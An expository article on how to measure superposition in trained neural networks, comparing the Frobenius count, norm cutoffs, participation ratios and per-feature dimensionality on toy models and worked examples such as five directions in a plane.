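# Measuring how much superposition a trained network uses

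## What superposition is and what a measure of it must count

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activation vector for that input. The vector's length, m, is the layer's width, and each position in it belongs to one neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, want to know which properties of the input these numbers represent. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as a text being in French or an image showing a dog's snout.

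Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern notion to early work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. It also links the idea to older mathematical work on compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements, and on frames, which are systems of vectors with more members than the space has dimensions. Researchers usually measure superposition in features per dimension. This ratio depends on the rule for counting features, and the proposed rules give different numbers for the same network.

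### Features as directions

Most work on superposition assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the m-dimensional space in which activation vectors lie. Write f_i for the value of feature i on some input and w_i for its direction. The activation vector is then

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n = W f,

where the m-by-n matrix W has the n feature directions as its columns. Only this step is linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the standard reference on the subject, note that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. They also note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The assumption has decent support and known exceptions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, cite the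 success of linear probes and of steering along single directions in its favour, and features spread over several interacting subspaces against it. They treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Two directions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. Non-zero orthogonal directions are linearly independent, so a space of m dimensions has room for at most m of them. If a layer represents more than m features, some of the directions must overlap. The cost of overlap appears when one tries to read a feature back. The obvious readout for feature i is the inner product of its direction with the activation vector:

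w_i·h = ||w_i||² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j.

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with w_i. Its inner products are entries of the Gram matrix W^T W.

Interference can stay small for two reasons. First, although only m directions can be exactly orthogonal, the number of almost orthogonal directions, with every pairwise cosine below some small bound, can grow exponentially with m. Second, many features are sparse, meaning they are zero on most inputs, and a feature adds nothing to the sum when it is zero.

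Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the role of sparsity with colours. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores amounts of red, green and blue along three directions 120° apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) produces the same activation vector as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), and later layers cannot distinguish them. If at most two of the three primaries are present at once, each vector corresponds to only one colour, but the layer cannot represent salmon or white, which require all three.

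### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would actually find such arrangements. They generated synthetic inputs with n features, each of them zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the n values into m < n dimensions. The transpose of the same matrix, a bias vector b and a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers by zero) then produce a reconstruction:

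f′ = ReLU(W^T W f + b).

Training minimises the squared error Σ I_i (f_i − f′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i. The baseline is the same model trained without the ReLU.

The linear baseline keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the inputs are. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. When the inputs are dense, a model with five features of different importance and two dimensions again stores two features in orthogonal directions and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the model stores four features in two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon.

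Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss into two parts. For the linear model it behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ||w_i||²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_j·w_i)².

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap. In this balance, representing more than m features never lowers the loss. With the ReLU added, an input on which only feature i is active, with value 1, causes interference of I_j ReLU(w_j·w_i + b_j)² in feature j. If the bias is zero or negative, a negative inner product causes no interference, and a slightly negative bias also removes the interference from small positive ones. As the features become sparser, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss, so representing more than m features can lower it.

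In the toy model we can inspect W directly. In a language model nobody knows the features or their directions in advance, so researchers commonly estimate the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on many activation vectors h from one place in the language model. Its encoder computes K numbers, z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in), and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum Dz of K learned directions, the columns of D. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, training minimises ||h − Dz||² + λ Σ_k |z_k|. The penalty drives most entries of z to zero, so the SAE rebuilds each h from a few directions. The columns of D usually have to keep unit length, because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without making z any sparser. Each of the K units is called a latent, and its column of D is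 the estimate of one feature direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a version of this method, in which the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, to take features out of superposition. The researcher chooses K before training, commonly several times m, so having more latents than dimensions is not by itself evidence of superposition. Interpretable latents are not enough to show superposition either, because dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, as Barez and colleagues point out. They still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

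### Polysemantic neurons

Interest in superposition grew out of the observation that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons without representing more features than it has neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a two-neuron example.

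If two features are stored along the two neuron axes, w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° gives w_1 = (0.707, 0.707) and w_2 = (−0.707, 0.707). The first neuron's activation is then 0.707(f_1 − f_2) and the second's is 0.707(f_1 + f_2), so both neurons mix both features. Yet w_1·w_2 is still zero, and the readout w_1·h returns f_1 with no interference from f_2. The rotation changes the neurons' responses but not the Gram matrix W^T W, where W has columns w_1 and w_2, because (RW)^T(RW) = W^T W for any rotation R.

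Trained networks can mix features across neurons for reasons unrelated to a shortage of dimensions. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers, x and y, which it does roughly by taking the difference between approximate squares of x + y and x − y. Varying x and y separately would reveal neurons that respond to both, even though the problem has only two dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues review, showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when the features do not outnumber the neurons. The average number of features per neuron therefore does not measure superposition. An orthogonal transformation can undo the mixing in the rotated example, but none can give each of five features its own neuron in a layer of two.

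### Overlap and recovery

The definition that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, propose refers to feature directions and leaves neurons out. It starts from a distribution of feature values, a matrix W with m < n, and a decoder ψ, which is any map from the activation vector back to feature values. The quality of recovery for feature i is

R_i² = 1 − E[(f_i − ψ(Wf)_i)²] / Var(f_i).

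A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's mean. A set F of features is in superposition, at tolerance ε, if both of these hold:

- Overlap: every feature in F has a non-zero inner product with at least one other feature in F.
- Recoverability: a single decoder achieves R_i² ≥ 1 − ε for every feature in F.

The overlap condition rules out the rotated pair, and the recoverability condition rules out directions that can be defined but carry no usable information. A plane contains infinitely many directions, but if five independent, continuously varying features are active on every input, no decoder can recover all five from two numbers. Whether a set of directions qualifies depends on the input distribution, the tolerance, and which decoders are allowed.

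This definition differs slightly from "more features than dimensions". Suppose a network with two dimensions stores two of three features along unit directions 60° apart and does not store the third (w_3 = 0). The two stored features overlap, and inverting a 2-by-2 matrix recovers both exactly. They are in superposition under Prieto and colleagues' definition, although there are only as many stored features as dimensions. Elhage and colleagues instead say that a linear representation is in superposition if W^T W is not invertible. Read literally, this criterion also includes networks whose features don't overlap. The toy model trained on dense inputs stores two features orthogonally and ignores three, so its 5-by-5 Gram matrix W^T W has rank 2 and no inverse. The criterion works only if we first remove the features that the network does not represent, and deciding which those are already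 requires a rule for counting.

### Five directions in a plane

A small case makes the candidate measures comparable. Let m = 2 and n = 5, and place five unit vectors at 72° intervals:

w_k = (cos 72°k, sin 72°k), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

Each direction has two neighbours at 72°, with inner product 0.309, and two at 144°, with inner product −0.809. Every row of the Gram matrix therefore contains 1 once, 0.309 twice and −0.809 twice, which sum to zero. The five feature values are independent and have equal variance.

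The arrangement is an idealized version of one that training produces. With five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon. They had to fit each model several times and keep the best solution, because gradient descent in two dimensions often got stuck. The pentagons lie slightly off the unit circle because the trained models have a small negative bias and weights rescaled to compensate for it.

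The assumption that features are independent matters, because interference can help reconstruct correlated features but carries no such information about independent ones. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress records of which words occur together in passages of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and found that words that tend to appear together had overlapping directions. The presence of "December" then contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", usually correctly.

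Whether the pentagon's features can be read out despite their overlap depends on how many are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are either 0 or 1, using the toy model's readout, ReLU(W^T W f + b). They prove a test for the largest k such that one fixed bias makes the output non-zero for exactly the active features whenever at most k are active. For the pentagon, k is 1. With a single active feature, any bias above −1 and no higher than −0.309 works. With two, no bias works. If feature 0 is inactive but both of its neighbours are active, their interference at its readout adds up to 0.618, so its bias must be −0.618 or lower. If feature 0 is active together with a feature whose direction is 144° away, its readout before the bias is only 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, so its bias must be above −0.191. A lookup table could still distinguish all sixteen patterns of at most two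 active features, because they produce sixteen different vectors. But if feature values vary continuously, the lookup table fails too, because both neighbours of w_0 at full strength give the same vector as feature 0 alone at 0.618.

### What there is to count

A measure could count the directions present. The pentagon has five, or 2.5 per dimension, whether or not anything can read them. A measure could instead count the dimensions that the activations occupy. The pentagon occupies two, as do two orthogonal features, so this count cannot distinguish a layer in superposition from one without it unless the number of features is also known. Overlap, the size of the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix, does distinguish these two cases. But it depends only on W, so it does not change when the features become denser.

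The number of recoverable values does change. If the pentagon stays fixed but its features fire together more often, fewer of them will pass a given tolerance. Usage is a separate quantity that depends on how active each feature is. If one of the five features occurs on only one input in a million, its direction keeps the same length and the same angles to its neighbours, but it contributes almost nothing to the total activation, so a measure that weights features by activity will give a result near four.

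The number of features per dimension also depends on which dimensions we count. If we place the same pentagon in a layer of width three and leave the third dimension empty, the overlaps and the recoverable values don't change. But we get 5/3 features per dimension if we divide by the layer's width, and 5/2 if we divide by the dimensions in use. Shi and colleagues found the word "capacity" similarly ambiguous. They distinguish seven quantities it can refer to, from the ratio n/m to the number of functions that a layer of a given width can compute.

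## Counting represented features from a known weight matrix

In the toy model, every feature has its own column of W, and the column's length shows whether the model represents that feature. If the column is all zeros, the feature never reaches the hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues therefore estimate the number of represented features with a single sum over the weights.

### The Frobenius count

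The toy model's readout fixes how long a column should be. A feature active alone gives ||w_i||² f_i before the bias, which equals f_i when the column has norm 1. A dropped feature does best with norm 0, because a very short column would recover little of the feature and still interfere with the others. If every norm is close to 1 or to 0, the squared norms add up to roughly the number of represented features:

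||W||_F² = Σ_i ||w_i||² ≈ number of represented features.

The Frobenius norm of W, written ||W||_F, is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Dividing the width m by the feature count ||W||_F² gives dimensions per feature, D* = m/||W||_F². The inverse, ||W||_F²/m, gives features per dimension.

The pentagon has five columns of norm 1 in two dimensions. Its count is 5, so D* is 0.4 and there are 2.5 features per dimension. A trained pentagon gives a slightly different figure because of its negative bias. With a bias of −0.1, for example, the model perfectly reconstructs a lone feature of value 1 when ||w_i||² − 0.1 = 1, so each squared norm must be 1.1. The five squared norms then add up to 5.5, or 2.75 features per dimension.

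Elhage and colleagues plotted D* against sparsity for models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The curve has two flat stretches, at 1 and at 1/2, and stays near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. At D* = 1/2 the squared norms sum to 60. In the weights there, they found the features in antipodal pairs, two to a dimension. They also report that the number of available features hardly matters as long as it is much larger than m, and that doubling m doubles the number of features learned, which is a good reason to state the result as a ratio.

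D* is an average over the whole matrix, so the pairs could not have been identified from the plateau alone. For example, six features can occupy three dimensions if five form a pentagon in two dimensions and the sixth has a dimension to itself. Ten such blocks would fill 30 dimensions with 60 features and give the same D* of 1/2.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used the Frobenius count to compare toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They take a value above 1 per dimension as proof of superposition, on the grounds that learned features have roughly unit norm. After adversarial training, in which half of the loss comes from inputs perturbed to make the reconstruction worse, the models had fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity. (Their printed formula divides by n, which they define as the number of features. That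 ratio could not rise much above 1, so the divisor must be the width.)

### What happens when the weights change scale

Doubling every entry of W quadruples the Frobenius count. The doubled pentagon has five columns of norm 2, so its count is 20, or ten features per dimension, although the columns still point in the same five directions. Halving the original weights lowers the count to 1.25, or 0.625 per dimension, so a test for more than one feature per dimension fails to detect the superposition.

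In the toy model, doubling W would multiply a lone feature's readout by four, and training would undo the change. But if the network reads the hidden layer with a separate decoder matrix, we can double W, halve the decoder, and get exactly the same outputs. The scale of W is then arbitrary, and so is the count. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the inverse of D*, but still use it as a baseline for toy models. They add that D* was designed for models with equally important features, not as a general measure of superposition.

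### Counting columns above a cutoff

One fix is to count the columns whose norm exceeds a cutoff τ, so that a column of norm 2 counts once, like a column of norm 1. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) sets τ to 1/2 because the norms in its toy models cluster near 0 and 1. When the clusters are clearly separated, any cutoff between them gives the same count.

A cutoff also resolves an ambiguity in Gorton and Lewis's result. The Frobenius count falls when a model drops features, but also when it keeps them all and shortens their columns. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained models of the same size at four sparsities between 0.78 and 0.90 and counted a feature as dropped if its column norm was below 0.01. The adversarially trained model dropped more features at all four sparsities, so shortened columns cannot fully explain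 the lower count. Elimadi chose this range because both kinds of model drop most features at sparsities of 0.7 and below, and both represent all of them at 0.98 and above.

In another experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 scaled-down features at every sparsity, while the ordinarily trained model dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90. The cutoff therefore identified the intended set, but this was an easy case because the amplitudes differ by a factor of 30, so the squared errors from dropping a feature differ by a factor of 900.

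A cutoff of 0.01 is also far below 1/2. A column of norm 0.02 passes it, though the toy model's readout would return only 0.0004 of that feature's value. Using 0.01 instead of 1/2 makes no difference when the norms fall into two tight clusters, but it could change the count by half when they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

### The participation ratio of squared column norms

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, avoid a cutoff. Writing s_i for the norm ||w_i||, they define the effective number of represented features as

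r = (Σ_i s_i²)² / Σ_i s_i⁴.

They call r the participation ratio of norms, but the a_i in the usual formula, (Σ a_i)²/Σ a_i², are here the squared norms. Squaring changes the result when the norms differ. For two columns with norms 1 and 0.5, r is 1.25²/1.0625, or about 1.47, whereas the participation ratio of the unsquared norms would be 1.5²/1.25 = 1.8.

If k columns share the same norm and the rest are zero, r equals k. Multiplying W by a constant c multiplies both the numerator and denominator by c⁴, so r does not change. For example, the pentagon gives 5²/5 = 5, and the doubled pentagon gives 20²/80 = 5.

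Guo and colleagues take r > m to mean superposition, and it does imply that some columns overlap. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r cannot exceed the number of non-zero columns, so if r > m, there are more than m non-zero columns, too many to all be orthogonal. But columns can also overlap without r exceeding m, as when two columns are 60° apart in a plane and r is only 2. The value of r also gives no information about whether any decoder can recover the features.

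Guo and colleagues used r to study the effect of widening a toy model. Their main experiment has 10,000 equally important features. On average, 50 are active on each input, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Every column starts as a random unit vector, so a feature counts as dropped only if training has shrunk its column.

In narrow models the trained norms split into two groups, one near zero and one of order 1, even though the features are statistically identical. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As the width grows, more features join the represented group, until at a critical width m* the two groups merge and every feature's column has nearly the same length. The fraction r/n rises continuously to 1 at that point, so they call the change a continuous phase transition. They used a single random seed for most settings, after ten-seed runs of several settings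 showed deviations too small to see in the plots.

Guo and colleagues explain the transition by comparing the error from dropping a feature with the error from representing it. Dropping a feature adds error roughly equal to its mean squared value, whatever the width. Representing it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features E and shrinks as the model gets wider. When E is large but still a small part of the total number of features n, this comparison gives a critical width proportional to E log(n/E). An extra feature also interferes with all those already represented, so the transition comes at twice the width at which representing and dropping a feature add the same error. With feature strengths between 0 and 2, the constant in their approximation is 1, so 50 active features out of 10,000 give a critical width of about 265. In the trained models of this setting, they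 treat widths from 350 upwards as full representation, so the formula's estimate is somewhat low but close to the right size.

A model that represents only some of the features can still use superposition. The ratio r/m was above 1 at every width tested, and it peaked around the transition. Beyond the transition, all 10,000 features are represented, so r stays constant and r/m falls as 10,000/m, from ten features per dimension at width 1,000 to five at width 2,000. This decline comes from the fixed number of features in the data, so a lower ratio in a wider model need not mean that the model drops more features.

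Guo and colleagues also let some features fire more often than others. The represented features then have unequal norms, and r no longer equals their number. For k non-zero columns,

r = k / (1 + c²),

where c is the standard deviation of their squared norms divided by the mean. A c of 0.3 lowers r by about 8%. Guo and colleagues keep r/n as their indicator in this case because its abrupt change of behaviour at the transition survives. How frequency affects the norms seems to depend on training: in their models the more frequent features had shorter columns, while Liu and colleagues found that frequent features were more likely to exceed norm 1.

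### Where the counts disagree

The table applies the three counts to four matrices, all with the pentagon's directions. Dividing an entry by two gives features per dimension.

| Column norms | Frobenius count | Norms above 1/2 | Participation ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.632 for all five | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 11.32 | 3 | 1.54 |

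The matrix with column norms 3, 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4 violates an assumption behind each count. The Frobenius count assumes that represented features have norm 1. Here the longest column contributes 9 to the sum of squared norms, and the total is more than twice the number of columns.

The cutoff separates represented from dropped features cleanly only if there is a gap between their norms, but two columns have norm 0.4, which lies between the groups. They fall below a cutoff of 1/2 but above Elimadi's cutoff of 0.01, which gives a count of five. A cutoff relative to the longest column's norm would make the count independent of scale, and setting it at half that norm would reduce the count to one.

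The participation ratio assumes that represented features have comparable norms. Here the long column dominates both sums, so the ratio is only 11.32²/83.05 = 1.54. This is below m = 2, even though five non-zero columns in a plane must overlap.

That column may be long only because of the units we use to measure its feature. The contribution of feature i to the activation vector is f_i w_i, which stays the same if we multiply f_i by 3 and divide w_i by 3. Rescaling the first feature this way changes its column norm from 3 to 1 and raises r from 1.54 to 3.61 without changing any activation vector. So r stays the same when all columns are scaled by the same factor, but it can change when they are scaled by different factors. The toy model avoids this problem by giving all features the same range of values.

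Sensitivity to scale is not always a defect. A linear version of the toy model could learn the pentagon with norms of 0.632, or √0.4, from five independent, equally important features that are active on every input. At these norms, W^T W is exactly a projection onto a plane in the five-dimensional space of feature values, and no linear reconstruction from two numbers has a lower error. The model reconstructs each feature with an R² of 0.4, so across all five it recovers two features' worth of variance, which is the Frobenius count. The other two counts are 5, which suggests superposition.

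Elhage and colleagues chose the Frobenius norm with this dense case in mind. With dense inputs, nothing favours the individual features, and the model may store arbitrary combinations of them, but the sum of the squared weights is the same in any basis. In their model with 400 features, D* = 1 means the squared column norms sum to 30. If this total were spread evenly, each column would have a norm of about 0.27, so a cutoff of 1/2 would count no features and r would be 400.

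None of the three counts depends on the angles between columns. If all five unit columns pointed in the same direction, each count would still be 5, even though the layer would store only the sum of the five features.

### When W is unknown

These calculations require a matrix with one column per feature. The weight matrices of a trained language model are available, but their columns correspond to neurons or to coordinates of the previous layer, so the sum of their squared entries measures the size of the weights rather than the number of features. Gorton and Lewis accept that exact measurement is possible only in toy models. For the image classifier ResNet18, they instead use a proxy, the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, which they expect to rise with superposition.

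The obvious substitute for W is the decoder matrix D of an SAE. Bereska and colleagues found that the Frobenius count fails on SAE weights even when the SAE was trained on a toy model. It must fail when every column of D is constrained to unit length, as is usual, because the squared norms then sum to K, the number of latents the researcher chose before training. The other two counts also equal K, since all K columns pass any cutoff below 1 and the participation ratio is K²/K = K.

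## The fraction of a dimension each feature occupies

Column norms do not show whether a feature has a dimension to itself or shares it with others. Elhage and colleagues needed that distinction to explain the plateau at two features per dimension, so they assigned each feature its own number. The dimensionality of feature i is

D_i = ||w_i||² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is the unit vector along w_i and the sum runs over all n features, including i itself. The numerator is the squared length of the feature's own column. The denominator projects every column onto the direction of w_i and adds up the squares. If every other column is orthogonal to w_i, the two are equal and D_i is 1. Any overlap makes the denominator larger and D_i smaller.

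Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied how a network divides its dimensions among features, and measured each feature's share by its capacity,

C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)².

This is the same quantity. Since ŵ_i·w_j = (w_i·w_j)/||w_i||, multiplying the numerator and denominator of D_i by ||w_i||² gives

D_i = ||w_i||⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)² = C_i.

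In terms of the Gram matrix, D_i is the square of the i-th diagonal entry divided by the sum of squares along row i. The formula is undefined for a column of zeros. Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0 in that case.

### Values for regular arrangements

For unit columns the numerator is 1, so D_i is one over the sum of squares in the feature's row of the Gram matrix.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Inner products with the other columns | Sum of squares in the row | D_i | Sum of all D_i |
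|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | −1/2 twice | 3/2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | −1/3 three times | 4/3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 0.309 twice, −0.809 twice | 5/2 | 2/5 | 2 |

Doubling every column multiplies the numerator and denominator of C_i by 16, so the doubled pentagon also gives 2/5. Rotating all the columns together also leaves C_i unchanged.

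Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature in their trained toy models. The values clustered at these four fractions, at 3/8 (eight features in three dimensions, arranged as a square antiprism) and at 0 for features the model had dropped. Some expected fractions were missing, such as 3/5, the average for five features spread over a sphere as a triangular bipyramid. This shape combines a triangle in one plane, whose features each have a dimensionality of 2/3, with an antipodal pair on the perpendicular axis, whose features each have 1/2. Features in the plane do not interfere with features on the axis, so each keeps the dimensionality it would have in the triangle or pair alone.

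The features' individual values therefore distinguish arrangements that have the same D* of 1/2. Six features in three dimensions can form three antipodal pairs, which give six values of 1/2, or a pentagon plus a feature with its own dimension, which give five values of 2/5 and one of 1.

### The sum cannot exceed the rank

In every row of the table, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues observed that this happens when features are "packed efficiently" in some sense. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the sum can never be higher:

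Σ_i D_i ≤ rank(W) ≤ m,

where the rank is the number of dimensions that the columns span.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof that also bounds each feature separately. Let A = WW^T, an m-by-m matrix. The denominator of C_i is then w_i^T A w_i. Let A⁺ be the pseudoinverse of A, which inverts A on the space spanned by the columns and is zero on everything orthogonal to it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

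||w_i||⁴ ≤ (w_i^T A w_i)(w_i^T A⁺ w_i).

Dividing by w_i^T A w_i gives D_i ≤ ℓ_i, where ℓ_i = w_i^T A⁺ w_i is known in statistics as the leverage score. The leverage scores add up to the trace of A⁺A, which is the rank of W, so the sum of the D_i is at most the rank of W.

The two sides are equal only if every non-zero w_i is an eigenvector of A, meaning that A stretches or shrinks it without turning it. The columns must therefore fall into groups that occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, and within each group their squared projections must add up to the same total along every direction in the subspace. The pentagon meets this condition as a single group, since A is 5/2 times the identity matrix. Two unit columns 60° apart don't meet it, as each has D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, so the sum is 1.6 although the rank is 2.

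That pair also shows how D_i differs from the leverage score. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, D_i is the squared correlation between f_i and w_i·h, the readout along the feature's own direction. Scherlis and colleagues considered the leverage score as an alternative definition of capacity, and suspected, without checking, that it is the squared correlation between f_i and the best linear readout. They were right. With unit variances, the covariance between f_i and h is w_i and the covariance matrix of h is A, so the usual regression formula for explained variance gives w_i^T A⁺ w_i, which is the leverage score. For the columns 60° apart, both leverage scores are 1, because inverting the 2-by-2 matrix recovers both features exactly. D_i is 0.8 because the readout along w_i is worse than the best linear readout.

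Leverage scores have their own drawback as a measure of superposition: they add up to the rank for every matrix, balanced or not.

### Why the total says little about superposition

The dimensionalities of two orthogonal features in a plane add up to 2, and so do those of the five features in the pentagon. The total measures how much of the available space the columns use and how evenly they use it. A model can use all of the space with or without superposition.

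Scherlis and colleagues derive this for a toy model that computes something instead of compressing its input. The target is Σ v_i f_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, and the model's output is ||Wf||² plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment κ, which is larger for sparser features. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (||w_i||² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)².

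The second sum, the error from overlap, equals Σ_i ||w_i||⁴ (1/D_i − 1). If the column lengths are fixed, raising any D_i lowers the error, so in the best solution the D_i add up to m, the largest total possible.

How the network divides its m dimensions among the n features depends on their kurtosis, κ. When κ is below 3, the m most important features get a full dimension each and the others get none. When κ is above 3, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions, and if all n features are equally important, each gets m/n of a dimension. For a feature that is active with probability p and, when active, uniform on an interval centred on zero, κ is 9/(5p), so sharing becomes possible once p drops below 0.6. The dimensionalities add up to m in both cases.

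Experiments by Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the same nearly holds for the ReLU toy model of Elhage and colleagues. They trained 3,200 models with 1,024 equally important features each, using 32 widths from 16 to 512, 50 sparsities from 0 to 0.99 and two random seeds. The sum of the D_i was close to m throughout but fell slightly short, by an amount that depended on sparsity. Since W still had full rank, the shortfall must equal the sum of the gaps ℓ_i − D_i, so it came from columns that were not exact eigenvectors of A.

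Random directions produce part of this result without any training. Random unit vectors in m dimensions have a mean squared inner product of 1/m, so with n of them, each D_i is about 1/(1 + (n − 1)/m). For 1,024 random directions, the D_i sum to about 99% of the bound at width 16 but only 67% at width 512. Saturation in the wide models is therefore evidence about what training does, but in the narrowest models almost any spread of directions would produce it. Ivanov and colleagues checked saturation only in toy models.

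If the sum is close to m, the informative number is the average over the features that the model represents. With k such features, the average is about m/k, and its inverse is the number of features per dimension, which is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the pentagon and 1 for two orthogonal features. Calculating this average requires k, which has to come from one of the rules for counting represented features from their column norms. Once k is known and the sum is m, the average gives no information beyond k/m. Its use on an SAE is limited for the same reason, because the average over K decoder columns can be at most m/K, and the researcher sets that limit by choosing K.

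### Very short and very long columns

D_i compares a column with its overlaps, so it can be high for a feature that the layer hardly stores. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0, 10⁻⁶) are orthogonal, so both features have a dimensionality of 1, but the toy model's readout would return only 10⁻¹² times the second feature's value.

This happens only if the short column is orthogonal to every other column. Suppose we shrink w_i towards zero without changing its direction. If any other column has a component along that direction, the numerator of D_i goes to 0 while the denominator stays above a fixed positive number, so D_i goes to 0. When the other columns span the whole layer, at least one of them has such a component, whatever the direction of w_i. Scherlis and colleagues use the same observation to justify setting the capacity of a zero column to 0.

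Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit of sparse autoencoder features, claims that an overlapping short column also scores 1. The example is a matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶). The third column has squared norm 2×10⁻¹², and its unit vector has a squared projection of 1/2 on each of the other two columns, so

D_3 = 2×10⁻¹² / (1/2 + 1/2 + 2×10⁻¹²) ≈ 2×10⁻¹².

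Bal's formula uses w_i in the denominator instead of the unit vector ŵ_i. Without the normalisation, the denominator is also about 2×10⁻¹², so the ratio is 1. This violates the rank bound, because the first two features have dimensionalities of almost exactly 1, and a third value of 1 would bring the sum to about 3 in a plane, where it can be at most 2. The two formulas agree for unit columns, so Bal's other test cases, orthonormal features and an antipodal pair, give correct results.

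The omission may affect one of the audit's findings. In a toy model with 160 features, 20 dimensions and 99% sparsity, Bal reports D_i ≈ 0.08 for every feature and a mean squared norm of about 1.40. Because the dimensionalities fall below the audit's cutoff of 0.1 for a feature in superposition but the columns are long, Bal proposes a separate regime of "diffuse sharing". The printed formula equals the correct D_i divided by ||w_i||². The code seems likely to use it too, because Bal writes that a unit test enforces the value of 1 for the three-column matrix, and the correct formula would fail that test. If so, the correct value is about 0.08 × 1.40 = 0.11, which is above the cutoff and matches the value for 160 random unit directions in 20 dimensions. The correction also raises the sum of the dimensionalities from 13 to about 18 out of a possible 20, closer to what Ivanov and colleagues found.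 The many-way overlap that Bal describes would still be there, but it would count as ordinary superposition. The advice to check ||w_i||² alongside D_i is sound either way, given the orthogonal example.

Like the participation ratio of squared norms, D_i stays the same if we scale every column by the same factor, but it depends on the units in which we measure each feature. If we triple one column of the pentagon and divide that feature's values by 3, its dimensionality rises from 0.4 to 9/10.5 = 0.86, while that of its two neighbours at 72° falls to 0.31 and that of the two features at 144° falls to 0.13. There is no standard choice of units for the features of a language model.

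### Training examples in place of features

The formula for D_i takes a set of vectors, and these do not have to be feature directions. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, applied it to training examples. They trained toy models with 10,000 features, each zero with probability 0.999, on fixed sets of T examples instead of an unlimited supply, and rescaled each example to length 1. Writing h_t for the activation vector of example t, they define the example's dimensionality as

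||h_t||² / Σ_s (ĥ_t·h_s)²,

where ĥ_t is the unit vector along h_t and s runs over all T examples.

At width 2 and with few examples, the columns of W looked disordered and the feature dimensionalities were small. But the activation vectors of the T examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, so each example had a dimensionality of 2/T. Henighan and colleagues take this to mean that the model memorises its data by treating each example as a feature. With many examples, the pattern reversed. Five features formed a pentagon and had large dimensionalities, while the examples had small ones. Between the two regimes, neither set of vectors had a clear structure, and the loss on new data rose before falling again.

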